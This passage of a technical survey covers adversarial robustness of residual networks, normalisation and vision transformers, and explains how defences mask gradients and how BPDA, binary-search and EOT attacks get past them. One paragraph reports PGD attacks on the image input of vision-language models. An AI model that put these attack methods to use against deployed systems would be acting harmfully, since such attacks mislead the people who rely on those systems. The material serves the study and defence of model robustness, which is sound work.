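| Jacobian of every branch | Enlargement by one block | Enlargement by 16 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5\,I$ | 1.5 | 657 |
| $0.5\,R$, where $R$ is a rotation by 90° | 1.118 | 6.0 |
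| $-0.5\,I$ | 0.5 | 0.000015 |

All three have the same bound, but only the first reaches it. In the third, each branch subtracts half of the input, so the residual stack shrinks differences as much as the plain one.

A tiny Lipschitz constant doesn't show that a classifier is good either. Two CIFAR-10 images can be at most $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ apart in the ℓ2 norm, so the outputs of the plain stack can differ by at most 0.00085. To separate two classes by even one logit, the final layer would have to enlarge these differences about 1,200 times, and it would enlarge the attacker's changes by the same factor. Robustness depends on how much the logits change relative to the margin. For example, multiplying all logits by 100 makes the Lipschitz constant 100 times larger but leaves every prediction the same, including those on attacked images.

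In practice, training would give the plain network larger weights. With $L_l = 1.5$, its bound is also 657, so comparing the two designs at equal $L_l$ is unfair.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, nevertheless use upper bounds to rank architectures. From least to most robust, their order is DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and the transformer ViT-B-16. VGG16 is a plain network, and its bound is the product of the spectral norms of 16 layers (the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a layer's weights can lengthen a vector). For ResNet18 they give

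$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|W_{\text{cov}}\|\,\prod_{l=1}^{12}\big(1+\|W_{l,1}\|\,\|W_{l,2}\|\big)\,\|U\|$$

where $W_{\text{cov}}$ and $U$ are the weights outside the residual blocks. The ranking appears to rest on the number of factors in each product rather than on their size. If every layer has the same spectral norm, the ResNet18 bound is at least 1,700 times the VGG16 bound, whatever that norm is, which would reverse the order of the two. Zhang and colleagues call their ranking a trend and accept that trained weights may change it. They report that it largely agrees with their experiments, but this agreement gives little support to the bounds.

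### How normalisation can amplify a difference

Batch normalisation complicates these calculations because, during training, it divides by a quantity that depends on the inputs. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can make the Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even if no weight matrix enlarges its input.

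In their model the input is a $k \times k$ matrix $X$ whose rows are the examples of a batch and whose columns are features. Each layer multiplies $X$ by an orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths, and then divides every column by its own length. There are no skip connections and, in the basic version, no activation functions. The proof follows two inputs that start almost identical:

1. The first input, $X_0$, has columns of length 1 that point in nearly the same direction, with an inner product of $1-\varepsilon$ between any two. (Here $\varepsilon$ is a small number and not an attack budget.) The second, $Y_0$, is a matrix at distance $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ whose columns are linearly dependent.
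2. At each layer, the researchers choose an orthogonal matrix that makes the normalised columns of $X$ point in more varied directions. They measure this by $\det(X^\top X)^{1/k}$, which is 0 for dependent columns and 1 for perpendicular ones. A suitable matrix always exists that multiplies this measure by at least a fixed $r > 1$, until it is close to 1.
3. The columns of $Y$ remain dependent, because neither operation can make dependent columns independent.
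4. After $m$ layers, $X$ has nearly perpendicular columns and $Y$ still has dependent ones, so the two are at least a constant distance apart.

In a deeper network, the two inputs can start closer together. For $k=2$, the ratio of the final to the initial distance grows at least as fast as $r^m$, up to a constant factor. Adding a linear classifier turns the pair into an adversarial example, in which an exponentially small change flips a prediction that had a constant margin. The proof also extends to normalisation that subtracts the mean, and to ReLUs if a constant shift keeps all their inputs positive, so that they never switch off.

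Normalization can also amplify small changes, even in a single layer. For example, a matrix with columns $(1, 0)$ and $(0.001, 0)$ is 0.002 away from one with columns $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.001, 0)$. After each column is divided by its length, the matrices are 2 apart, so the layer has enlarged the difference 1,000 times. Replacing 0.001 with smaller numbers can make this factor arbitrarily large. Real software adds a small constant before dividing, which limits how much a single layer can amplify a difference. Soleymani and colleagues state that their conclusion still holds with such a constant.

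A more serious limitation is that the proof depends on dividing by the current column length, whereas an attacker normally faces a trained network, which normalises with stored values instead. A channel with a small stored standard deviation can still enlarge an attack considerably, but that is an ordinary linear effect. The theorem also concerns specially chosen weights and inputs. In the paper's own simulations, random pairs of nearby inputs showed almost no growth with depth.

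Soleymani and colleagues tested the idea on ResNet56, a residual network trained on CIFAR-10. They treated each image as a matrix of pixels and compared four kinds of random noise of equal strength. Noise that changed only the matrix's singular values, which kept the image's existing patterns of rows and columns, did much less harm than noise added independently to pixels, rows or columns. This agrees with their prediction that new directions in the input do the most damage.

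However, the theorem is about the rank of a batch, while the experiment is about the structure of a single image. Noise that preserves an image's own patterns might also be less harmful to a network without normalisation. Removing normalisation from otherwise similar networks can test its role more directly.

### Fragile features in the data

A rival explanation attributes the vulnerability to features in the data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call a feature useful if it correlates with the true class, and non-robust if an attacker can reverse that correlation within the budget. For example, a faint texture might help distinguish cats from dogs in new photographs, but tiny pixel changes can replace it. Standard training rewards any useful correlation, so a network learns to rely on such textures and an attacker can exploit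 them.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" picked a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, used PGD to make a ResNet-50 predict that class, and relabelled the altered image accordingly. Most of the new labels look wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified about 63% of the unmodified test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing. In a second version, all images of a class were given the same wrong label, so the visible content of an image consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still about 44%. The small changes must therefore have contained information useful for classifying real images.

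Ilyas and colleagues trained several network architectures on images altered to fool the ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images also tended to be the easiest to fool with adversarial examples made on the ResNet-50. If different architectures learn the same fragile features, they will share much of the same weakness, with or without skip connections.

In the reply *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled one network but hardly transferred to others. Networks trained on these examples with the target labels learned little about the real classes, so the changes contained few useful features. He also built a dataset without useful fragile features, and standard training on it still produced a vulnerable network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples of both kinds can exist. Their account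 is strongest for attacks that transfer between models, whereas a white-box attacker needs only an error in one network.

The data-based account is compatible with the dimension argument. Fragile features can explain why the gradient points in a particular direction, and the number of inputs helps explain why a small step in that direction has a large effect.

### Residual networks with a guaranteed bound

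Lipschitz constants are more useful when the designer controls them. Suppose the map from images to logits has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at most $L$. The difference between two logits can then change by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$. A correct prediction with margin $M(x)$ therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

This is a certificate, which holds against every attack within that distance, including those not yet invented. The fraction of test images with a large enough certified distance is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under an attack is an upper bound.

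The certified distance is 0.35 with $L = 1$ and a margin of 0.5, but only 0.011 with $L = 657$ and a margin of 10, so a loose bound on $L$ makes the certificate nearly useless. Changes within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can have an ℓ2 norm as large as 1.74, and covering them with $L = 1$ takes a large margin of about 2.5.

A small Lipschitz constant does not in itself prevent accurate classification. If two images of different classes are 10 apart (about 0.18 per value) and $L = 1$, the difference between the two classes' logits can change by up to 14 from one image to the other, which allows a margin of 7 on each. However, it is hard to build a network that satisfies the constraint and can still learn a complicated function.

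The simple bound $\prod(1+L_l)$ is a poor design tool. Keeping it below 2 over 16 equal blocks requires $L_l \le 0.044$, which almost switches the branches off. A better method is to make each branch work against the skip path, as in the third row of the table of branches above. The convex potential layer does this:

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|_2^2}\,W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$$

The layer's Jacobian is $I - 2WDW^\top/\|W\|_2^2$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active ReLU and a 0 for each inactive one. The eigenvalues of $WDW^\top$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|_2^2$, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1. The layer therefore never increases the distance between two inputs, whatever $W$ is, and neither does a stack of any number of such layers.

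This layer's branch has just one ReLU stage, while an ordinary residual block's branch contains several layers. In *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network*, Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025) tried to guarantee a chosen Lipschitz constant $\mathcal{L}$ for branches of any depth. They express the requirement as a large matrix having no positive eigenvalues. Computing these eigenvalues in closed form is impractical, so they use the Gershgorin circle theorem. It places every eigenvalue within a disc centred on one of the diagonal entries, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. If no disc extends above zero, the network satisfies the bound.

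The discs are often much larger than necessary, and the resulting limits on the weights are severe. If $a_i$ scales the skip path and $b_i$ scales the branch, one condition for ReLU networks is

$$|c_{ji}| \le \frac{\mathcal{L}^2 - a_i^2 - |a_i||b_i|}{d_1\,\lambda_j}$$

where $c_{ji}$ is a weight in the branch's first layer, $d_1$ is that layer's width and $\lambda_j$ is a positive auxiliary number. For an ordinary skip connection, $a_i = 1$. If the block must not enlarge distances, $\mathcal{L} = 1$ and the numerator becomes $-|b_i|$. The condition then holds only if $b_i = 0$, and the block does nothing but copy its input. Allowing a larger $\mathcal{L}$ leaves some room for the branch, but the allowances multiply from block to block. Juston and colleagues acknowledge that their method suppresses the non-linear parts and makes the network behave like a simple linear transformation. A linear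 classifier cannot come close to the clean accuracy of an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10, so in this design the guarantee costs most of what the residual branches are there to provide.

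## Experiments that change one part of the architecture

In theory, skip connections can enlarge an attacker's changes or shrink them, depending on what the branches learn. To test this in trained networks, researchers change one component, keep the rest of the network and its training as similar as they can, and attack both versions.

### Removing the skip connections

Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, trained pairs of small CIFAR-10 networks. The two networks in each pair had the same number of weights, but only one had skip connections. They repeated this at several depths and two widths, and attacked every network with FGSM.

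At the smaller width, the residual networks were consistently more robust than the plain ones, and their robustness increased with depth. At the larger width, the plain networks were more robust at two of the depths. On the whole, these results are the opposite of what one would expect if skip connections caused the vulnerability.

However, differences in accuracy without an attack seriously confound the comparison. Plain networks become hard to train as they get deeper, as Cazenavette and colleagues saw in their own networks. An image that a network misclassifies without an attack cannot count towards its robust accuracy. Suppose a plain network classifies 70% of the unmodified images correctly and a residual one 85%, and an attack succeeds on half of those images for each network. Their robust accuracies are then 35% and 42.5%, although both resist the attack equally well. Testing only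 on images that both networks classify correctly would remove much of this effect.

FGSM is also too weak for the purpose, since a network that resists it better may still have no robustness against PGD.

The exceptions at the larger width remain unexplained. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that those residual networks reached zero training loss so early that they missed the stage of training in which robustness normally improves. But in a training curve from the same paper, an ordinary feed-forward network becomes less robust as training continues.

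They expected skip connections to help because of a theory about sparse coding, which represents an input $x$ as a combination of a few columns of a matrix $B$:

$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Bw\|_2^2 + \lambda\|w\|_1$$

A layer with a ReLU computes a rough solution $w$ to this problem. One can also combine the weights of all layers into a single large matrix and treat the whole network as one such problem. The solution is less sensitive to noise when the columns of the matrix point in very different directions. Skip connections fill in additional blocks of the matrix, which lowers the smallest possible similarity between its columns, but training does not necessarily bring a network close to that minimum.

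Later work has relied heavily on this experiment. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, call it a "well-founded observation" that residual connections make networks more robust, citing only Cazenavette and colleagues. Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, also report a notable difference between residual and non-residual networks of similar complexity, but their perturbations did not depend on the model, so their result provides little evidence about gradient attacks.

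### Following the skip connections backwards

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, left the networks intact and changed how the attacker computes the gradient. When backpropagation reaches a residual block, one part of the gradient passes through the skip connection and the other through the branch. Their Skip Gradient Method (SGM) multiplies the branch's part by a decay factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $A_l$ for the Jacobian of the branch in block $l$, the Jacobian of $n$ blocks becomes

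$$J_\gamma = (I + \gamma A_n)(I + \gamma A_{n-1})\cdots(I + \gamma A_1)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is the ordinary Jacobian. A path through $k$ branches has weight $\gamma^k$, so with $\gamma = 0.5$ a path through one branch counts half and a path through ten branches counts about a thousandth. The network's predictions stay the same because only the backward pass changes. SGM adds no computation and works with PGD or any other gradient attack.

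Wu and colleagues tested SGM in transfer attacks. They made adversarial examples on five ResNets and three DenseNets, which have many more skip connections, and applied them to Inception v3, which has none. The attack took 10 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, on 5,000 ImageNet images that all eight source models had classified correctly. With $\gamma = 0.5$, these were the shares of images that Inception v3 misclassified:

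| Source model | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 23.2% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 | 24.4% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.8% | 36.7% |
| ResNet-101 | 23.0% | 38.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 26.6% | 44.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 30.7% | 57.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 30.9% | 60.5% |
| DenseNet-201 | 36.0% | 65.5% |

Attacks that use a ResNet as the source work better with a stronger decay. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the success rate of adversarial examples made on ResNet-152 rose to 57.2% on Inception v3 and from 45.0% to 79.9% on VGG19, another network without skip connections. SGM also helped against three adversarially trained targets, including an Inception v3 on which the success rate rose from 12.5% to 31.6%.

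The results support the paper's claim that skip connections are a security weakness, but only for transfer attacks. When the attacker knew the weights of ResNet-152, ten steps of ordinary PGD succeeded on 99.91% of the images and SGM on 99.87%. On DenseNet-201 the figures were 99.89% and 99.67%. SGM had no advantage here, as expected, because the ordinary gradient gives the best small step against the source model and SGM deliberately distorts it. The distortion seems to remove details that matter only to the source model, which helps when attacking a different model.

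SGM improved single-step white-box attacks. With FGSM on ResNet-152, the success rate rose from 71.5% to 76.9%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the part of the gradient from the skip connections remains more reliable over a long step. PGD does not require this reliability because it recomputes the gradient after each short step.

They also conclude that adversarial examples transfer better from networks with more skip connections. For ordinary PGD on ResNets, the effect is weak at most. ResNet-152 has 50 residual blocks and ResNet-18 has eight, but their success rates differ by little more than three percentage points. The deeper networks also differ in much more than their number of skip connections.

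*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, extended the method to networks whose blocks contain parallel paths of different lengths. The extended method multiplies the gradient by $\gamma$ for every layer with weights that it passes through, so short paths count more than long ones. With Inception v3 as the source, this raised the success rate of PGD on VGG16 from 29.7% to 45.4%. The gain was similar with ResNet-50 as the source, from 45.0% to 58.7%. Inception v3 has no skip connections, so the advantage probably comes from favouring short paths, whether or not skip connections provide them.

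Wang and colleagues also found that sending the whole gradient through the skip connections weakens the attack, because too little information about the input is left. The gradient through the residual branches is therefore useful even in a transfer attack.

### Batch normalisation

The evidence against batch normalisation is more direct. In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) compared networks with and without it on five standard datasets. They report that batch normalisation reduces robustness to small adversarial changes and to noise by "double-digit percentages".

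They also replaced batch normalisation with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. After this change, vulnerability no longer grew with the number of inputs. That fits the finding by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that strong regularisation can remove this growth. However, the experiment removed batch normalisation and added a penalty at the same time, so batch normalisation may not be responsible for the whole effect.

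The weakness may arise because the stored means and deviations come from unmodified images, and an attack shifts the values inside the network away from them. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) links the weakness to this shift. It cites Xie and colleagues, who used separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images during training and achieved high accuracy on several classification datasets.

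If this explanation is right, batch normalisation should do less harm after adversarial training, when its statistics include attacked images. Huang and colleagues adversarially trained networks with different kinds of normalisation and found that batch normalisation performed best overall. On CIFAR-10, it reached 51.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 49.3% for instance normalisation, which normalises each image separately. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it reached 16.3%, compared with 8.2% for instance normalisation.

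These results do not contradict those of Galloway and colleagues, because every network in the comparison used some form of normalisation. The advantage was not universal. On CIFAR-10, group normalisation, which uses groups of channels within one image, did slightly better under PGD (55.8% against 55.4%). Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation in an adversarially trained ImageNet network, which raised ℓ∞ robust accuracy from 31.5% to 34.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 64.6% to 62.6%.

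Batch normalisation seems to reduce robustness under standard training and to have little effect on it under adversarial training. Plain networks can also use batch normalisation, so it could make residual networks vulnerable independently of their skip connections.

### Redesigning the residual block

Huang and colleagues ran the largest set of controlled experiments on residual networks, adversarially training more than 1,200 networks. Their standard procedure was TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions under attack. They limited perturbations to 8/255 and trained most networks for 100 epochs.

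The first experiment varied the order of operations. In WideResNet's basic block, which has two 3 × 3 convolutions, the pre-activation order gave substantially higher robust accuracy than the original order. Pre-activation makes the skip path a cleaner copy of the input, so one would not expect it to help if skip connections were harmful. However, it also moves the ReLUs and the normalisation inside the branch, which might explain the gain.

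Next came changes to the branch itself. A bottleneck block first reduces the number of channels with a 1 × 1 convolution, then applies a 3 × 3 convolution and expands the channels again. The middle convolution can be split into parallel groups ("aggregated"), or into groups that each also receive the previous group's output ("hierarchical"). Squeeze-and-excitation (SE) multiplies each channel by a factor computed from the whole image. These are the CIFAR-10 results for networks of nearly equal size, with 262 to 270 million weights:

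| Block | Clean accuracy | Under PGD, 20 steps | Under PGD with CW loss, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 85.51% | 56.78% | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck | 85.47% | 57.49% | 55.07% |
| + aggregated convolution | 85.47% | 57.50% | 55.53% |
| + hierarchical convolution | 86.29% | 59.48% | 56.94% |
| + modified SE | 86.55% | 60.48% | 57.78% |

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of a skip connection by adding one around the SE module, which left the number of weights and the amount of computation unchanged. The standard SE module had lowered the bottleneck network's accuracy under the CW attack from 55.07% to 54.52%. With the skip connection, this accuracy rose to 55.95%, and clean accuracy rose too. They suspect that SE suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly and that the extra connection limits this. The result concerns a small added module rather than the main skip connection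 of a block.

### Depth, width and the number of weights

Huang and colleagues also trained networks with 343 combinations of depths and 512 combinations of widths for the three groups of blocks. Neither total depth nor total width correlated substantially with robust accuracy. However, among networks that required the same amount of computation, robust accuracy varied considerably with how the blocks and channels were distributed across the groups. The best networks had fewer blocks and a smaller widening factor (the multiple of the usual number of channels) in the last group than in the first two.

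In 2021, Hanxun Huang and colleagues had already found that reducing the capacity of the last group of blocks improves robustness. Their network, WRN-34-R, is a WideResNet with its channels distributed differently. The later study found that, for a fixed amount of computation, robust accuracy peaked when the ratio of the total number of blocks to the sum of the three widening factors was about 7 to 3. WideResNet-28-10 has 12 blocks and widening factors that sum to 30, so by this rule it is far too wide and shallow.

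The RobustResNets combine this rule with the redesigned block. These are their results on CIFAR-10 with the same adversarial training for every network:

| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36.5 million | 84.62% | 51.66% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 million | 85.80% | 53.23% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 85.51% | 52.80% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 million | 85.46% | 54.42% |
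| RobustResNet-A2 | 39.0 million | 85.80% | 55.49% |
| RobustResNet-A4 | 147 million | 87.10% | 56.29% |

RobustResNet-A1 is more robust than WideResNet-70-16, although it has about one fourteenth as many weights. It needs about the same computation as WideResNet-28-10 and has roughly half as many weights.

For large networks, Huang and colleagues' own results cast doubt on their claim that architecture can matter as much as the method of adversarial training, or more. Longer training and better data augmentation, without extra images, raise WideResNet-70-16 from 52.80% to 60.07%, a gain of 7.3 points. RobustResNet-A4 reaches 61.10% with improved training, so its lead over WideResNet-70-16 shrinks from 3.5 points to 1.0.

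The best activation function also depends on the training procedure, so a comparison under a single procedure is weak evidence about the function itself. Earlier studies found that smooth functions such as SiLU work better than ReLU in adversarial training. Huang and colleagues found ReLU better in most cases with their standard procedure, but SiLU better with the longer one. Smooth functions also worked well only if weight decay did not apply to the learned scale and shift of batch normalisation.

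### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

Components can also interact. Croce and Hein (2022) changed a ResNet-50 step by step into ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that uses design choices from transformers. They briefly adversarially trained each version on ImageNet with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, then tested it on 1,000 images using Auto-PGD with the same budget and with an ℓ2 budget of 2, which was not used in training.

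Three of the changes explain most of the gain in ℓ∞ robustness. The first is a "patch stem", in which the first convolution processes non-overlapping patches of the image. The second replaces ReLU with GELU, a smooth alternative. The third uses depth-wise convolutions, which filter each channel separately, and adds channels to compensate.

| Version | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ robust accuracy | ℓ2 robust accuracy |
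|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| With GELU | 61.8% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| With patch stem | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| With patch stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| With all three changes | 64.6% | 35.0% | 38.2% |
| Complete ConvNeXt-T | 65.2% | 37.9% | 29.5% |

GELU alone raised ℓ∞ robust accuracy by 1.5 points and the patch stem alone lowered it by 0.7, but together they raised it by 5.3. Someone who tested only one change at a time would have rejected the patch stem and missed most of the improvement. The effects of the single changes are also close to the limit of what can be measured, because a robust accuracy near 30% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

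With longer training, Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy of 36.7% for a ResNet-50 with GELU, 44.0% for one that also had the patch stem and depth-wise convolutions, and 46.2% for ConvNeXt-T. All three networks have skip connections, so a residual network can gain almost ten points of robust accuracy from changes elsewhere in its design.

### Residual networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers replace most convolutions with attention but keep the skip connections. Comparing them with ResNets therefore tests the effect of changing almost every part of the architecture except the skip connections.

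With standard training, which network looks more robust depends on the attack. When Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk attacked vision transformers and residual networks in 2021, the networks' accuracies differed widely under FGSM, but PGD broke both kinds. Results were similar for patch attacks, which can change the pixels in a small square of the image without limit. Earlier work had reported robust accuracies of 6.25% for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and 24.00% for ResNet-50. Croce and Hein tried every position on a grid, kept the most promising fifth and optimised those patches further. Their square covered only about 0.5% of the image, but it reduced robust accuracy to 0.0% for DeiT-S and 1.2% for ResNet-50, on a different set of test images.

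Differences in training can also be mistaken for differences in architecture. New transformers usually come with newer training recipes, whereas many published ResNets use old ones. According to Croce and Hein, in 2021 Shao and colleagues judged transformers more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, but Bai and colleagues then found that the gap might disappear with similar training. With adversarial training, replacing ReLU with GELU was enough to make a ResNet as robust as DeiT.

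Croce and Hein tested the adversarially trained networks from Bai and colleagues under several threat models. Both had trained only against ℓ∞ changes of 4/255:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 66.4% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| ℓ2, 2 | 15.6% | 40.1% |
| ℓ1, 75 | 3.1% | 21.7% |
| Patch of 16 × 16 pixels | 14.5% | 21.4% |

The two are equally robust to the attack they trained on, but the transformer resists the other attacks much better. Much of this advantage under ℓ2 attacks may come from dividing the image into patches. In the ConvNeXt experiment, the patch stem alone raised a ResNet-50's ℓ2 robust accuracy from 16.7% to 35.4%.

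Changes in the opposite direction can also help. Cheng, Duan and colleagues (2023) added convolutions and a hierarchy of layers to transformers in *RBFormer*, and reported gains over the original designs of up to 16.12% on CIFAR-10 and 5.04% on ImageNet. The most robust designs in these studies mix elements of both families.

Many vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, also use vision transformers to process images. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) used untargeted PGD on the image input of two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. Both gave fewer correct answers under attack, so PGD remains effective on the image input of these much larger systems. Llama 3.2 Vision was less accurate to begin with but lost less accuracy, especially at larger budgets. The two models differ in their image encoders, language models and training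 data, so it is unclear which of these explains the smaller loss.

### Skip connections as a cause

These experiments make it unlikely that skip connections are the main cause of the vulnerability. VGG19 has none, yet it misclassified almost 80% of the images when the attacker used only another network's gradients. When researchers added or removed a skip connection, the version with it was usually more robust. Changing the branches, the first layer or the training had large effects while the skip connections stayed in place.

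None of these experiments compares networks with and without skip connections after standard training, at equal clean accuracy and under a strong attack. Cazenavette and colleagues used only FGSM, and their deeper plain networks trained badly. Huang and colleagues included a basic block without its skip connection in one comparison under the CW attack, but they trained those networks adversarially and discussed only the residual blocks.

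Such a test would be practical with shallow networks, because the 18-layer plain and residual networks of He and colleagues had the same number of weights and almost the same error on ImageNet. An experimenter could train several copies of each and run PGD on them with both the cross-entropy and the margin loss, at small perturbation budgets such as the 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255 that Cheng and colleagues used for their normally trained networks. The test would not show whether skip connections matter more in very deep networks, where it is hard to train a plain network to the same accuracy.

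## How defences hide gradients and how attackers recover them

PGD can measure a network's robustness only if following the network's gradients leads towards errors. Some defences change the gradients far more than the predictions. PGD fails against a residual network with such a defence, so the network's measured robust accuracy rises, even though adversarial examples remain as close to the images as before.

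### Masked gradients and robust predictions

A model masks its gradients at a correctly classified image $x$ if an adversarial example exists within the budget, but following the gradient does not lead to one, however many steps the attack takes. With $z_t$ for the attack's position after $t$ steps, this means

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} M(x+\delta) < 0 \quad \text{but} \quad M(z_t) > 0 \ \text{ for every } t$$

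The model is robust at $x$ if the minimum itself is positive. An attack can also miss an adversarial example because it stops too early, but running more steps would fix that.

A single pixel is enough to show the difference. Let the pixel be $x = 0.42$ and the budget 0.1, and write $r(x)$ for $x$ rounded to the nearest tenth. Here are three classifiers:

| Margin | Value at 0.42 | Slope at 0.42 | Distance to the nearest error | Robust within 0.1? |
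|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.45 - x$ | 0.03 | −1 | 0.03 | No |
| $0.45 - r(x)$ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.03 | No |
| $0.6 - x$ | 0.18 | −1 | 0.18 | Yes |

The first two classifiers agree on the label of every pixel value, apart from a tie at exactly 0.45, so they are equally vulnerable. But the second classifier's margin is a step function, with zero slope between jumps and undefined slope at them, so PGD started at 0.42 never moves. The third classifier's gradient still points towards the boundary, but the classifier is robust because the boundary is too far away to reach.

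A random start would soon expose this staircase, because 35% of the allowed values lie above 0.45. Random changes to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, are much less likely to cause an error.

### Three forms of obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence's design necessarily causes, and distinguishes three forms of it.

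**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because a component has no derivative or causes numerical errors. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, as does every other value above 0.6 and up to 0.7. Buckman and colleagues designed the encoding to break the near-linear behaviour that FGSM exploits. Because it changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, they built a special attack for it. Under that attack, the model still classified 50% of CIFAR-10 images correctly at a budget of 0.031. Adversarial training with the same attack raised the figure to 80%.

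**Stochastic gradients** come from randomised defences. Xie and colleagues resized each ImageNet image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 pixel frame. The gradient for one size and position can be wrong for the next. There are 12,528 combinations, and they called an attack on a large number of them computationally "impossible". The strongest attack they tested used a small fixed set of combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8%.

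**Vanishing or exploding gradients** occur in very long computations. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, runs a generative model repeatedly to replace each image with a more probable one nearby, then passes the result to an ordinary ResNet. Backpropagation through this procedure multiplies a long chain of derivatives. If each of 1,000 stages shrank the gradient by a tenth, about $1.7 \times 10^{-46}$ of it would remain, which is too small for a 32-bit number. If each stage enlarged it by a tenth, the gradient would overflow. Song's team ruled out an attack on the complete defence because of this problem and the computation required, and claimed 46% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

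### Replacing a component in the backward pass

BPDA, or backward pass differentiable approximation, is Athalye and colleagues' remedy for components with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence first applies a component $h$ and then a differentiable network $f$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f(h(x))$ is $J_h(x)^\top\,\nabla f(h(x))$, where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of $h$. The attacker chooses a smooth function $s$ that behaves like $h$ and uses its Jacobian instead:

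$$\nabla_x f(h(x)) \;\approx\; J_s(x)^\top\,\nabla f(u)\Big|_{u = h(x)}$$

Many defences clean the image before classification, so that $h(x) \approx x$. The attacker can then take $s(x) = x$, whose Jacobian is the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to the gradient of $f$ at the cleaned image. Each step of the attack goes as follows:

1. Run the complete defence on the current image, including the real $h$.
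2. Backpropagate from the loss to the output of $h$ as usual.
3. Continue to the pixels through $s$ instead of $h$.
4. Take a PGD step and test the new image on the complete defence.

In a two-pixel example, a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest tenth, and the margin is $f(u) = u_1 - u_2^2 - 0.45$, where $u$ is the rounded image. The image before rounding is $(0.62, 0.33)$, and the attack's budget and step size are both 0.05.

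The forward pass rounds the image to $(0.6, 0.3)$, where the margin is $0.6 - 0.09 - 0.45 = 0.06$. The gradient of $f$ there is $(1, -2u_2) = (1, -0.6)$. Backpropagation through the real rounding function would multiply both entries by zero, but BPDA passes them on unchanged. The attacker therefore lowers the first pixel and raises the second, which gives $(0.57, 0.38)$. The real defence rounds this to $(0.6, 0.4)$, where the margin is $0.6 - 0.16 - 0.45 = -0.01$, so the image is misclassified. The change to the first pixel had no effect, because 0.57 still rounds to 0.6.

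This wasted movement helps explain why Athalye and colleagues often needed more steps with BPDA than without it. They also found that the attacker must keep the real component in the forward pass. Using the substitute in both the forward and backward passes did not work on PixelDefend and was many times less effective on thermometer encoding.

BPDA relies on the substitute following the component's overall trend, so it can fail when there is no such trend. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes such a case, a detector that rejects an input if gradient descent needs too many steps to change its label. The detector's designers had attacked it by combining four loss terms, using BPDA for two of them. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a high-confidence adversarial example and used a binary search to move it back towards the original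 image until the detector accepted it. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector caught none of the examples. They conclude that BPDA suits only functions that are already almost differentiable.

### Averaging over random choices

For randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues used EOT, or expectation over transformation. The attacker knows how the defence makes its random choices but not which choice it will make next, and so attacks the average output:

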